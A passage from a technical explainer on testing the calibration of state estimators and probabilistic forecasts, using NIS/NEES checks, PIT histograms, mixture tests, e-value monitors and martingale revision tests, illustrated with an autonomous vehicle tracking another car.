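With one measurement per step, the check misses even a tenfold error in the variance at nearly three in four steps. Four more measurements make understated measurement noise almost impossible to miss but hardly help detect understated process noise.

A formula that Piché derives for a simpler case explains the difference. Take n measurements of one quantity, each with an assumed noise variance ρ, and a prediction with a claimed variance π. Then

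NIS = n × v/ρ + d²/(π + ρ/n),

where v is the variance of the measurements around their own mean and d is the distance from that mean to the prediction. The prediction doesn't appear in the first term, which only asks whether the sensors disagree with one another more than they should. With five measurements it accounts for four of the five degrees of freedom. If the object has moved in a way that the model doesn't allow for, all five measurements shift together, and only the second term grows.

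A car with five good sensors can check its noise figures quickly, but it checks its model of other drivers about as slowly as a car with one sensor. Engineers mainly worried about the motion model can test the second term separately, against the bound for one degree of freedom, so that agreement among the sensors doesn't weaken the test.

Piché also proposes a variant that compares each measurement with the estimate after the update. Its value is never larger than the NIS, so with the same bounds it can't raise an overconfidence alarm that the NIS would miss. But it is better at detecting excessive caution. When the measurement noise was ten times smaller than assumed and each step had five measurements, it flagged 92% of steps, compared with 56% for the NIS.

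The paper's bounds for a five-step window, 3.25 and 20.48, are actually the two-sided 95% bounds for ten degrees of freedom. The correct bounds for five are 0.83 and 12.83, so anyone reusing bounds from the paper should recompute them first. A correct filter's five-step sum would fall below 3.25 about a third of the time, but Piché reports 2%, so the windows may have been ten steps long. This makes the detection rates for these windows, 63% and 66%, hard to interpret.

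### How long the window should be

A longer window can detect smaller faults, but it takes longer to fill. The next table gives the chance that a full window exceeds its one-sided 5% bound for the scalar filter above. In one case, fog doubles the radar's standard deviation, which makes its variance four times the assumed 12. In the other, the variance is one and a half times the assumed value. Both cases assume that the filter's errors have settled at their new size.

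| Readings in the window | Bound on the sum | Flagged with 4 times the noise variance | Flagged with 1.5 times the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 11.07 | 68% | 17% |
| 20 | 31.41 | 98% | 34% |
| 100 | 124.34 | over 99.9% | 82% |

A long moving window is slow to react to a new fault because it still contains readings from before the fault began. When the fog comes down, the expected sum passes its bound after about 3 readings with a window of 5, after 5 readings with a window of 20 and after 10 with a window of 100. For the smaller fault, the expected sum passes its bound after nearly 60 readings with the longest window and never reaches it with the two shorter ones.

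The choice of window length therefore depends on how large a fault would make A's plans unsafe. A planner that leaves a wide margin can tolerate a noise variance that is 50% too large for the minute or two that a long window takes to detect it. Fog must be detected sooner, which requires a short window. A monitor can run both, but the 5% in the table applies to one test of one window. If the monitor repeats its tests at every step, it needs stricter bounds to keep false alarms rare.

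B may also be in view for only a few seconds, which at ten readings per second is long enough to fill a window of 20 but not one of 100. To test for small faults, A has to add up results from many vehicles, which works only if the fault affects its predictions of all of them. A fault in predicting one unusual vehicle, such as a pickup towed backwards, may be over before any window has enough readings to show it.

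### Readings that the tracker discards

Most trackers ignore readings far from the prediction, because these may be reflections or belong to another object. They use a *gate*, a limit on the NIS above which the tracker discards the reading. If the monitor receives only the readings that pass the gate, it misses the high NIS values that are the best evidence of overconfidence.

Or calculated how much this lowers the average. For a reading with two components and a gate that accepts a fraction g of a correct filter's readings, the average NIS of the accepted ones is

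2 × [1 + (1 − g) ln(1 − g)/g].

With g = 0.95, the average over accepted readings is 1.685, compared with 2 over all readings. If two candidates fall inside the gate and the tracker uses the nearer one, the average drops to 0.91. An estimator could then report only half the true variance, and its accepted readings would still look normal.

The problem is worse in the fog example, where a gate at 3.84 removes the roughly 30% of readings that exceed it. The other 70% have an average NIS of about 1.1, if we ignore the effect of the discarded readings on the filter. An engineer who expected an average of 1 would see almost nothing wrong.

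As a correction, Or suggests dividing the average by the factor to which gating reduces it in a correct filter, here 1.685/2 = 0.84. In 1,200 simulated runs, a filter that adjusted its noise variance to raise the average NIS of accepted readings to 2 settled on about 0.80 times the true variance. With the corrected average, it settled on 1.04 times the true variance. The correction helps with tuning, but a safety monitor should also compute the NIS before the gate, or at least count the rejections. If a gate designed to discard 5% of readings discards 30%, that is strong evidence of a fault, unless the scene has many stray reflections.

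### Predictions that are not Gaussian

The chi-squared bounds are wrong for distributions with heavy tails or several peaks. For a single quantity, a more general check is the *probability integral transform*, or PIT:

u = F(y),

where y is the outcome and F(y) is the probability that the estimator gave to values no greater than y. If A predicts a Gaussian with a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 4, and B turns up at 54 metres, then u = 0.84. When the predicted distributions are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The reason is that u is below 0.3, say, exactly when the outcome is below the point that the estimator gave a 30% chance of not exceeding, which should happen in 30% of cases. If a sensor supplies the outcome, F has to include the sensor's noise.

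Engineers plot many such values in a histogram. A flat histogram is consistent with calibration. A U-shape means that too many outcomes fall in the tails of the predictions, so the estimator is overconfident. A hump in the middle means that the predicted uncertainty is too large. A slope shows bias. For example, if the histogram is higher on the left, outcomes fall too often in the low part of the predicted range, so the predictions are too high.

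*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) illustrates these shapes with forecasts whose standard deviations are 0.75, 1 and 1.25 times the correct value. With Gaussian errors and ten bars, the two outermost bars together should contain 20% of the outcomes for the correct forecast, about 34% for the overconfident one and about 11% for the cautious one. A one-sided check can count the outcomes in those two bars.

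Chance also makes histograms uneven. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) takes the normal range for each bar from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. With 100 predictions and ten bars, each bar should contain about 10 outcomes, and anything from 4 to 17 is normal. The forecast whose standard deviation is three-quarters of the correct value would put about 17 in each outer bar, at the top of that range. With 1,000 predictions, the normal range is 81 to 120, and the same forecast would put about 168 in each outer bar.

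These ranges assume independent cases. Errors of forecasts made at the same time are often correlated, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that this can invalidate formal tests of flatness. A should therefore contribute one prediction per encounter to each histogram. States with several components have no single ordering from low to high, as *Forecasting* (2020) notes, so in practice A can apply the PIT to the one number that matters most for its decision, such as B's distance from the junction.

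Like other signs of calibration, a flat histogram doesn't show that a forecast is informative, as *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) points out.

### An exact test for predictions with several peaks

At a junction, B may go or wait, so a good prediction of its position often has two peaks. Many estimators represent this as a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions. Ahmed, Burks and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Consistency Tests for Gaussian Mixture Filters using Normalized Deviation Squared Statistics*, derived a test for such estimators. They compute

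q = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

where x is the outcome and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the whole mixture. This looks like the NEES, but it doesn't have a chi-squared distribution, so the bound has to come from the mixture itself.

The two-peaked prediction from the previous section puts B near 40 metres or near 60, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 1 metre around each. The mixture has a mean of 50 and a variance of 101. If the prediction is right, B is nearly always 8 to 12 metres from the mean, and q exceeds 1.34 in only 5% of cases. The chi-squared bound of 3.84 would accept B at 69 metres, which is nine standard deviations from the nearer peak.

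To find the exact distribution of q, Ahmed and colleagues consider one peak at a time. If the state comes from that peak's Gaussian, q is a quadratic function of Gaussian variables, and standard software can compute its distribution. They then average these distributions, weighted by the peaks' probabilities, to get the distribution of q for the mixture. For a sum over several time steps, every combination of peaks adds a term. Five peaks and ten steps give 9,765,625 terms, so in practice the software keeps only those with the largest weights.

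The test's criterion is one-sided, which suits a safety check. For every limit, real outcomes must stay within that limit at least as often as the estimator's distribution implies.

Ahmed and colleagues tried the test on a simulated platform that locates itself from radio signals in a street with reflections. At the 1% level, a filter with the correct model scored 18.56 over 15 time steps, below its bound of 28.84. A filter with a wrong motion model scored 15.54 over 4 steps, above its bound of 12.26. The test needs nearly independent errors, so the steps were 5 apart for the correct filter and 30 apart for the faulty one, whose errors persisted. The chi-squared bounds, 30.6 and 13.3, would have given the same results. These runs therefore show that the exact test works, but it is needed for cases like the two-peaked prediction above. The runs also used the true position. A vehicle on the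 road would have to use predicted measurements instead, and Ahmed and colleagues say that the method extends to them.

Neither q nor the PIT detects every bad mixture. If B's true position follows a Gaussian centred on 50 metres with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the two-peaked prediction is badly wrong, but q is small because B stays closer to 50 metres than predicted. The PIT values pile up near 0.5, which looks like excessive caution. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their measure works poorly when the peaks are far apart. A coverage check on the smallest 95% region would reveal the error quickly, because that region consists of two bands, each about 4 metres wide, around 40 and 60 metres, and B would be inside them in only about 9% of cases.

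### Faults that the innovations hide

An estimator can pass every test on its measurements and still be overconfident about the state. Suppose A's radar overstates every distance by 5 metres. In the scalar filter above, the estimate drifts until it is also 5 metres too large. From then on, the predicted and actual readings contain the same 5-metre error, so the innovations average zero and the NIS averages 1. But the NEES averages (3 + 25)/3, or about 9.3, when it should average 1. A monitor that uses the same radar can't detect this fault, however long its window is. It needs another source of position, such as a camera or a lidar with its own calibration.

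The state may also have a component that the sensors don't measure. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) simulated a system that tracks a drone by the ordinary mobile-phone signals it reflects. One transmitter and one receiver gave the drone's range, rate of approach and compass direction, but not its height, so the filter used an assumed height. The NIS averaged 0.55, when a correct filter would average 3, so the filter looked far too cautious when judged by its measurements. But its NEES averaged 23.29 instead of 4, which means its true squared error was about six times its own estimate.

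Changing the measurement noise could not have fixed this, because a larger value would have lowered both averages and a smaller one would have raised both. Gurung and colleagues attribute the overconfidence mainly to a steady range bias of about 8 metres and to the assumed height and simple motion model. When they set the assumed height to 15 metres instead of the true 55, the error in one horizontal direction rose from 7.3 to 33.7 metres. A second transmitter made the height measurable, and the final height estimates then averaged 55.3 metres. The true position was known because this was a simulation, whereas operators of a real mast would have had only the NIS, which was reassuring.

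Errors can also cancel when results are averaged across situations. If an estimator reports 0.75 times the correct standard deviation in rain and 1.25 times in dry weather, and half the cases are in rain, the two outer bars of the PIT histogram together contain 22% of the outcomes, close to the expected 20%. A's specification requires testing each situation separately, which prevents this.

Cancellation between directions is harder to notice. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (Forsling, Julier and Hendeby, 2024) gives an example with two state components whose true variances are 8 and 2 and whose covariance is 1. The estimator reports the right variances but a covariance of zero. Its NEES averages 2, as it should, even though ignoring the covariance makes it overconfident about some combinations of the two components.

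Forsling and colleagues therefore average the matrix uuᵀ instead of the single number uᵀu, where u is the rescaled error or innovation. The largest eigenvalue of the average estimates the largest ratio of true to claimed variance over all weighted combinations of the components. In the example it is 1.25. With a small sample, this eigenvalue exceeds 1 even when the estimator is right, so they derive bounds from the Wishart distribution, the matrix counterpart of the chi-squared distribution.

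They tested this on simulated targets whose random accelerations had four times the assumed variance in one direction and a quarter of it in the other. The largest eigenvalue of the innovation matrix crossed its 99.5% bound after about 30 steps on average. The ordinary NIS average showed no comparable sign of the fault.

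## Testing continuously without accumulating false alarms

A vehicle's monitor gets a new result after every encounter, and its engineers want to know quickly if the estimator has failed. The bounds in the previous section don't suit continuous testing because each holds only for a single test of a fixed number of cases.

Suppose A's engineers test coverage every evening on that day's encounters, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the estimator just meets its specification, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of one day's, slows the increase because successive tests share most of their data. A false alarm still occurs eventually, because the gap between the actual and expected number of misses, measured in standard deviations, eventually exceeds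 any fixed bound. Valentin points out that the problem can arise even within one evening. Ten independent tests at 5%, one for each of ten coverage levels, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

The engineers need a way to carry evidence over from one day to the next. Suppose a release lasts 1,000 days and the specification allows a 1% chance of a false alarm over its life. If the engineers divide that 1% equally among the evening tests, each test is allowed a 0.001% chance. Each test then has to detect a fault from a single day's data, so a fault that shows weakly on fifty separate days goes undetected.

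### A bet against the specification

Statisticians test continuously without accumulating false alarms by using imaginary bets. Before each outcome, a gambler bets that the estimator violates its specification. The payouts are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit if the estimator meets the specification. If the gambler's wealth grows a hundredfold, either the gambler was very lucky or the estimator doesn't meet the specification.

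An *e-value* is what 1 unit becomes after one such bet. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A gambler who reinvests everything has, after t bets,

Wₜ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ.

If the bets are exactly fair, this wealth is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. If the bets are fair or worse, it is a *supermartingale*, meaning that its expected next value is no higher than its present value. An *e-process* is a slightly more general running measure of evidence. It is never negative, and its expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 when testing stops, whatever stopping rule the engineers use.

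In 1939 Jean Ville proved the inequality that makes this useful:

Pr(Wₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

The proof is short. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or after n bets if it hasn't. The expected final wealth is at most 1. It is at least 1/α whenever the gambler reached the target, and never negative otherwise, so

(1/α) × Pr(target reached within n bets) ≤ 1.

Multiplying by α gives the bound for n bets. Since n doesn't appear in the bound, it holds for any number of bets.

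Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as an extension to all times at once of Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a non-negative quantity can be large. A's engineers can therefore check the wealth after every encounter and still keep the chance of ever seeing a false alarm below α.

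### A monitor for coverage

A's specification allows 5% of outcomes to fall outside two claimed standard deviations. Take one prediction from each encounter, and let M be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. A suitable bet is

E = 1 + λ(M − 0.05).

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses bets of this form to monitor language-model systems that look up documents before answering. With λ = 4, a miss multiplies the wealth by 4.8 and a hit by 0.8. The bet is fair if the miss rate is exactly 5%, since 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1. If the miss rate is lower, the gambler loses on average, so the test is one-sided and doesn't penalise caution.

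For a 1% lifetime bound, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. Three misses in the first three encounters trigger an alarm, as do four in the first eleven.

Suppose the estimator really misses 20% of the time. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.2 × ln 4.8 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 = 0.135

per encounter. The alarm level is ln 100 = 4.6, so it takes about 34 encounters to get there. The average delay is a few encounters longer, because the wealth can pass 100 only on a miss and usually overshoots.

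If the miss rate is exactly 5%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.134 per encounter on average, so the wealth usually shrinks, although rare runs of misses keep its expected value at 1. Because of the overshoot, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is about 0.6% instead of 1%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that engineers can use a lower threshold if they fix the maximum number of encounters in advance. They can still stop early, but they may lose the guarantee if they continue past the maximum.

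According to *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), e-processes often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed. The loss is moderate in this example. A single test after exactly 34 encounters, at the 1% level, would detect the 20% miss rate 70% of the time. The monitor raises an alarm by the 34th encounter in about 60% of cases, but it can also be checked after each of the 33 earlier encounters and after any number of later ones.

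The guarantee requires the chance of a miss, given what came before, to be at most 5% at every encounter. The encounters don't have to be independent, and the miss rate can vary within that limit. This is stricter than requiring an average of 5% over a year. An estimator that misses 15% of the time in rain and 1% in dry weather might meet the yearly average and still cause an alarm in a wet month. A's specification treats rain as a separate situation, so its engineers would want that alarm.

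### How much to stake

λ must lie between 0 and 20 to keep the wealth non-negative. At 20, a miss multiplies the wealth by 20, but the first hit reduces it to zero and the monitor can never raise an alarm again. A very small λ avoids this, but the wealth then grows slowly. The best bet against a miss rate q multiplies the wealth by q/0.05 after a miss and by (1 − q)/0.95 after a hit. The factors 4.8 and 0.8 are therefore the best choice against a miss rate of 24%.

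They rarely detect much smaller faults. Below a miss rate of about 12.5%, the logarithm of the wealth falls on average. At 10%, the expected wealth still grows, but only because of rare runs of misses, so an estimator that misses twice as often as it should will usually go undetected. The next table shows approximately how many encounters the wealth needs to reach 100 with this bet, with the bet designed for a 10% miss rate, and with the initial money split equally between the two.

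| True miss rate | Factors 4.8 and 0.8 | Factors 2 and 0.947 | Half the money on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | usually never | 223 | 257 |
| 20% | 34 | 48 | 39 |
| 32% | 13 | 25 | 15 |

Splitting the money at worst halves the wealth, which subtracts only 0.69 from its logarithm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general rule that the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of observations, at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the true distribution is from the one under test. It also warns that a valid e-process can have no power. Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee any chance of detection.

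Engineers can also adapt the bet to past data, as long as they fix it before the next outcome. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* does this for a different assumption. A barrier certificate assigns each state a non-negative number, which is at least 1 if the state is unsafe. If the number never rises on average as the system moves, its starting value is an upper limit on the probability of ever becoming unsafe. The monitor uses the factor 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in the number, so repeated rises build up evidence against the certificate. Engineers can vary the alarm level over an episode. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if they raise the level at the start, but lowering it then to detect problems sooner loosens the guarantee. In a trial with a robot controlled by a learned policy, evaluating the barrier and monitoring it took 0.43 milliseconds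 per step.

Hits and misses also ignore the size of each error. Let z be A's error divided by its claimed standard deviation. If the engineers trust the Gaussian shape, they can multiply the wealth by

½ × exp(3z²/8),

which is the probability density of z if the errors are twice as large as claimed, divided by its density if the claim is right. The factor is 0.5 for a perfect prediction, 2.2 for an error of two claimed standard deviations and 14.6 for three. If the errors really double, the wealth reaches 100 after about 6 encounters, compared with 13 for the coverage bet. The drawback is that errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian can cause false alarms even when the coverage clause holds.

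### Whether predictions are calibrated and whether calibration has changed

A coverage monitor checks one region. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, test the whole distribution using the probability integral transform (PIT), which is uniform between 0 and 1 when the predicted distributions are right. Any probability density on that interval averages 1 under the uniform distribution, so its value at the next PIT is an e-value. Arnold and colleagues fit the density to the past PIT values before each new outcome. If the forecaster is overconfident, the fitted density is U-shaped, and the e-value exceeds 1 when another outcome lands in a tail.

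They also derive one-sided versions. To test whether values tend to be larger than uniform ones, the gambler must use a density that never decreases. A can apply this test to the distance of the PIT from 0.5, which is too large too often when an estimator is overconfident. In simulations with 360 forecasts, the sequential tests of uniformity had about as much power as a standard test performed once at the end, but the standard test was more powerful for the one-sided hypothesis.

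Weather forecasts for 22 German stations show why the timing matters. At Schwerin, the histogram of PIT values for next-day wind forecasts looked almost flat over the whole period, and the final wealth was close to zero, but at the end of 2011 the wealth had been above 10 million. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias then changed direction. The opposite biases cancelled out in the histogram, and the gambler, who had learned to bet on the old bias, lost the winnings. The rejection in 2011 is still valid because Ville's inequality covers the highest value the wealth ever reaches. The later fall shows only that the bet no longer fits the errors.

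Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, tests whether calibration has changed. His PITMonitor takes as its hypothesis that the PIT values are independent draws from one distribution, whatever that distribution is. It works as follows:

1. Compute the PIT of the new outcome and find its rank among all values so far.
2. Divide the rank by the number of values, with a small random adjustment. While nothing changes, every rank is equally likely, so the result p is uniform between 0 and 1.
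3. Bet on p with a histogram of its past values. With 100 bins that each start with a count of 1, the e-value is 100 times the count in p's bin divided by the total count.
4. Update the evidence with Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)).
5. Raise an alarm when M reaches 1/α.

For example, after 50 values the counts add up to 150. If the next value falls in a bin that already holds three values, the e-value is 100 × 4/150 = 2.67. For an empty bin, the e-value is 0.67.

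The fourth step handles the unknown time of the change in a way equivalent to dividing 1 unit of wealth among infinitely many gamblers, the first of whom starts betting at step 1, the second at step 2 and so on. Their shares of ½, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so Ville's inequality applies to their total wealth. After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change happened by finding the split after which the values look least uniform.

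If an estimator has been overconfident by the same amount since its release, the distribution of its PIT values is far from uniform but doesn't change. The ranks of those values stay uniform, so PITMonitor should not raise an alarm. It can raise one when an estimator becomes better calibrated. PITMonitor therefore can't replace a calibration test in a safety specification, but it can show that an estimator has left the conditions in which its engineers approved it.

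Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. He compared it with seven existing detectors, including ADWIN, which adjusts its window length to the data.

| Type of change | Mean delay, PITMonitor | Mean delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, affecting all inputs | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 cases | 27 cases |
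| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

PITMonitor raised false alarms on 3.8% of the streams, within its 5% limit, and ADWIN on only 0.9%. Both detected the change in every remaining stream. ADWIN was better on every measure in this experiment, but it has no guarantee for the whole stream, because its bound applies to each window separately and the number of windows keeps growing. The 0.9% was measured over 2,500 cases and doesn't show what would happen over a million. Four of the other detectors, with their default settings, raised false alarms on roughly 90% or more of the streams.

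The delay of 1,919 cases is a serious weakness for road use, since a new kind of vehicle or junction would cause just this kind of local change. PITMonitor also has a limited time to react, because as values from after the change fill the comparison sample, new ones stop looking unusual. Farran suggests pairing PITMonitor with a faster detector that has weaker guarantees.

### Monitoring one aspect of calibration

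PITMonitor reacts to any persistent change, including harmless ones. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) instead monitors one chosen property of a model that predicts which mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the model's probabilities are too low overall, but it may still rank the borrowers correctly.

Xu describes the relation between the model's stated log-odds θ and the outcomes by

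log-odds of early repayment = α + βθ.

A calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1. The intercept α measures the overall level, and the slope β measures how strongly the outcomes follow the scores. A slope below 1 means the scores differ more than they should.

The method removes α by taking the number of early repayments in a month as given and using only which loans were repaid. Suppose the model gives one loan four times the odds of another, and exactly one of the two is repaid early. With a slope of 1, the probability that it was the first loan is 4/5. With a slope of 0.5, the odds ratio falls from 4 to 2, and the probability is 2/3. A refinancing wave multiplies both loans' odds by the same amount, so it changes neither probability. Each month's e-value compares the probability of the observed set of loans under a lower slope with its probability under the lowest acceptable slope.

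Xu applied this to monthly samples of 20,000 loans from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac. On data from January 2016 to August 2025, a monitor of the overall level first raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The slope product, which has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, raised no alarm for either model. A bank would take this as a reason to correct the level of the predictions and keep the ranking.

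Monitoring only the slope makes detection slower. In a simulation where the slope fell well below the limit, a restarted version of the slope monitor took a median of 45 months to raise an alarm. A conventional detector took 16, but it also raised alarms on 81% of the streams in which only the level had shifted, by a large amount. The slope monitor also assumes that loans in the same month are independent once the level is known, which a regional housing slump could violate.

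A could separate its own predictions in the same way. At rush hour, more drivers may pull out in front of A, while its estimator still correctly ranks which drivers are most likely to do so. An error in the overall level of the predicted probabilities is still a safety fault, because A's planner relies on the probabilities themselves. The separation mainly helps engineers decide what to repair.

### Faults that begin late

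The simple coverage monitor is slow to detect faults that appear after a long good period. After 1,000 encounters at a 5% miss rate, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth has typically fallen to about −134. If the miss rate then rises to 20%, the gambler needs about 1,000 more encounters just to recover the losses.

PITMonitor's mixture of starting times solves this for the coverage bet too. Xu uses another solution, a restarted sum:

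Dₜ = (1 + Dₜ₋₁) × Eₜ.

Here a new gambler arrives with a full unit at every step. The total stake grows without limit, so the lifetime probability of a false alarm is not bounded, but the average number of steps until a false alarm is at least the alarm level. The table gives rough detection delays for a miss rate that rises from 5% to 20% after 1,000 encounters.

| Monitor | Alarm level | Guarantee | Delay |
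|---|---|---|---|
| Single start | 100 | at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 1,020 encounters |
| Mixture of starting times | 100 | at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 136 encounters |
| Restarted sum | 100 | at least 100 encounters to a false alarm on average | 34 encounters |
| Restarted sum | 100,000 | at least 100,000 encounters to a false alarm on average | 85 encounters |

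A's specification allows a 1% chance of a false alarm over a release and requires an alarm within 50 encounters in 95% of cases if the errors double. After 1,000 good encounters, a mixture of coverage bets would meet that deadline in only about half of cases. With the Gaussian bet on error size, the mixture would meet it in about 95% of cases after 1,000 good encounters and about 90% after 10,000. The engineers therefore have to trust that the errors are Gaussian, relax one of the requirements, or accept a guarantee on the average time between false alarms.

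They also need several monitors, one for each clause and situation. Arnold and colleagues note that an average of e-values is itself an e-value, so ten monitors can share one alarm level. If one monitor reaches 1,000, the average reaches 100 even if the other nine are at zero. At a 20% miss rate, waiting for one monitor to reach 1,000 instead of 100 adds about 17 encounters to the delay.

### Predictions several steps ahead

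So far each outcome has arrived before the next prediction. Now suppose A follows B along a road and, every second, predicts where B will be four seconds later. By the time A can check one prediction, it has made three more that it can't yet check. If B brakes hard, all four may miss.

Multiplying the e-values as before would count one event four times. Four misses in a row multiply the wealth by 4.8⁴, or 531. If misses always came in fours and each prediction missed 5% of the time, the chance of a false alarm within the first eight predictions would be nearly 10%, though the monitor is supposed to keep it below 1% however long it runs. Each bet is fair given what A knew when it made the prediction, but A learns more before the outcome arrives.

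Arnold and colleagues split the predictions into interleaved series. With a horizon of h = 4, the first series contains predictions 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second contains 2, 6, 10 and so on. Within a series, each outcome arrives by the time A makes the next prediction, so multiplication is valid. The monitor averages the wealth of the four series.

This average is a valid e-value at any time fixed in advance, but Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. Someone who watches B brake can guess how the unfinished bets will end and stop the test at a favourable moment. Two corrections address this problem.

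One option is to replace each series' wealth with its highest value so far and divide the average by e × ln h, where e is about 2.718. This raises the alarm level from 100 to 377 for h = 4, and to 675 for h = 12.

The other correction assumes that the unfinished bets will lose as much as possible. Each series has at most one unfinished bet when the monitor stops, and the coverage bet can lose at most a fifth of the wealth, so an alarm level of 100/0.8 = 125 is enough. At a 20% miss rate, this gives a delay of about 143 seconds, compared with about 176 for the first correction. The advantage disappears for bets that can lose nearly all the wealth, such as those that use a fitted density that is close to zero somewhere.

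Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) faced this problem in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, with monthly forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, made 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They fit a density from the beta family, a flexible set of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. This density can come close to zero, so they use interleaved series and the first correction for the longer horizons.

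The method works best at one month ahead, where it needs no correction. One euro-area model, which summarises many economic series by a few common factors, passed a standard test on the full sample with a p-value of 0.815. But its e-process, after staying near 1 for most of the period, began to rise sharply in late 2022 and reached about 10 million. The model's uncertainty had been about right until the inflation shock and was far too small during it. Grob and colleagues examined nine models at four horizons in three economies, so one or two processes could exceed 100 by chance, but chance could not reasonably explain a value of 10 million.

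Long horizons leave little data in each series. The euro-area evaluation covers 175 months, which gives only about 14 outcomes per series at 12 months ahead. Large faults were still detectable. At three months ahead, the worst of three overconfident models crossed the corrected alarm level by mid-2021, early in the inflation surge. Smaller faults may have gone undetected. For a simple American forecast that assumes no change in inflation, the evidence of a fault weakened at longer horizons, although the standard test gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.005. Those p-values are doubtful because the standard test assumes independent cases, and successive 12-month forecasts share eleven of their twelve months.

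## Testing whether predictions fluctuate more than new information warrants

The tests so far compare a prediction with a measurement or an outcome. A's engineers can also compare a prediction with the one that replaces it. A *revision* is the change between two successive predictions of the same future quantity, such as B's position at time T. A good estimator's revisions go in unpredictable directions, and their size matches the fall in its claimed uncertainty. Both properties follow from a rule about averages.

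### Why the direction of a revision should be unpredictable

Let X be the quantity to predict and Iₜ the information available at time t. The prediction at time t is the expected value of X given that information:

μₜ = E[X | Iₜ].

One step later the estimator knows everything in Iₜ and possibly something more. Before the new information arrives, the expected value of the next prediction is

E[μₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[X | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[X | Iₜ] = μₜ.

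The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations. If we take the average of X given each thing we might learn, and then average over those things, we get the overall average of X. The predictions therefore form a martingale, like the wealth of a gambler who makes fair bets, and the expected revision is always zero.

*Beliefs Across Time*, a set of lecture notes by Denain and Steinhardt, uses the example of a forecaster who predicts on Monday and again on Tuesday whether it will rain on Friday. Suppose the forecast is 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday. Monday's forecasts are calibrated only if it rains on 80% of Fridays, and Tuesday's only if it rains on 20%, so they cannot both be calibrated. A forecaster who says 50% every Monday and then either 60% or 40% on Tuesday, equally often, can be calibrated on both days.

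The size of a revision may be predictable. If B is about to come out from behind a parked lorry, A can expect its prediction to change a lot, but it shouldn't know in which direction. If it did, it should already have changed the prediction.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test of how large revisions are. For an event with probability πₜ at time t, they define two quantities:

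movement = the sum of (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)² over all steps

uncertainty = πₜ(1 − πₜ)

If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement in its predictions equals the expected reduction in its uncertainty, regardless of the kind of evidence or how fast it arrives.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)² − [πₜ(1 − πₜ) − πₜ₊₁(1 − πₜ₊₁)] = (2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁).

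The first factor is known at time t, and the second is the revision with its sign reversed, which averages zero. The product therefore also averages zero, as does its sum over any number of steps.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two tosses of a fair coin. The probability that both land heads starts at 1/4. It rises to 1/2 if the first toss is heads and falls to zero if it is tails.

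| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The starting uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and none is left at the end. No single case has a movement of 3/16, so the test usually needs many series.

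The test ignores any revision that starts at 50%, because the factor 2πₜ − 1 is zero there. A forecaster who always went from 50% to 75% would pass despite violating the martingale property. The plain average of the revisions would reveal this violation, so engineers should check it as well.

### How much movement is too much

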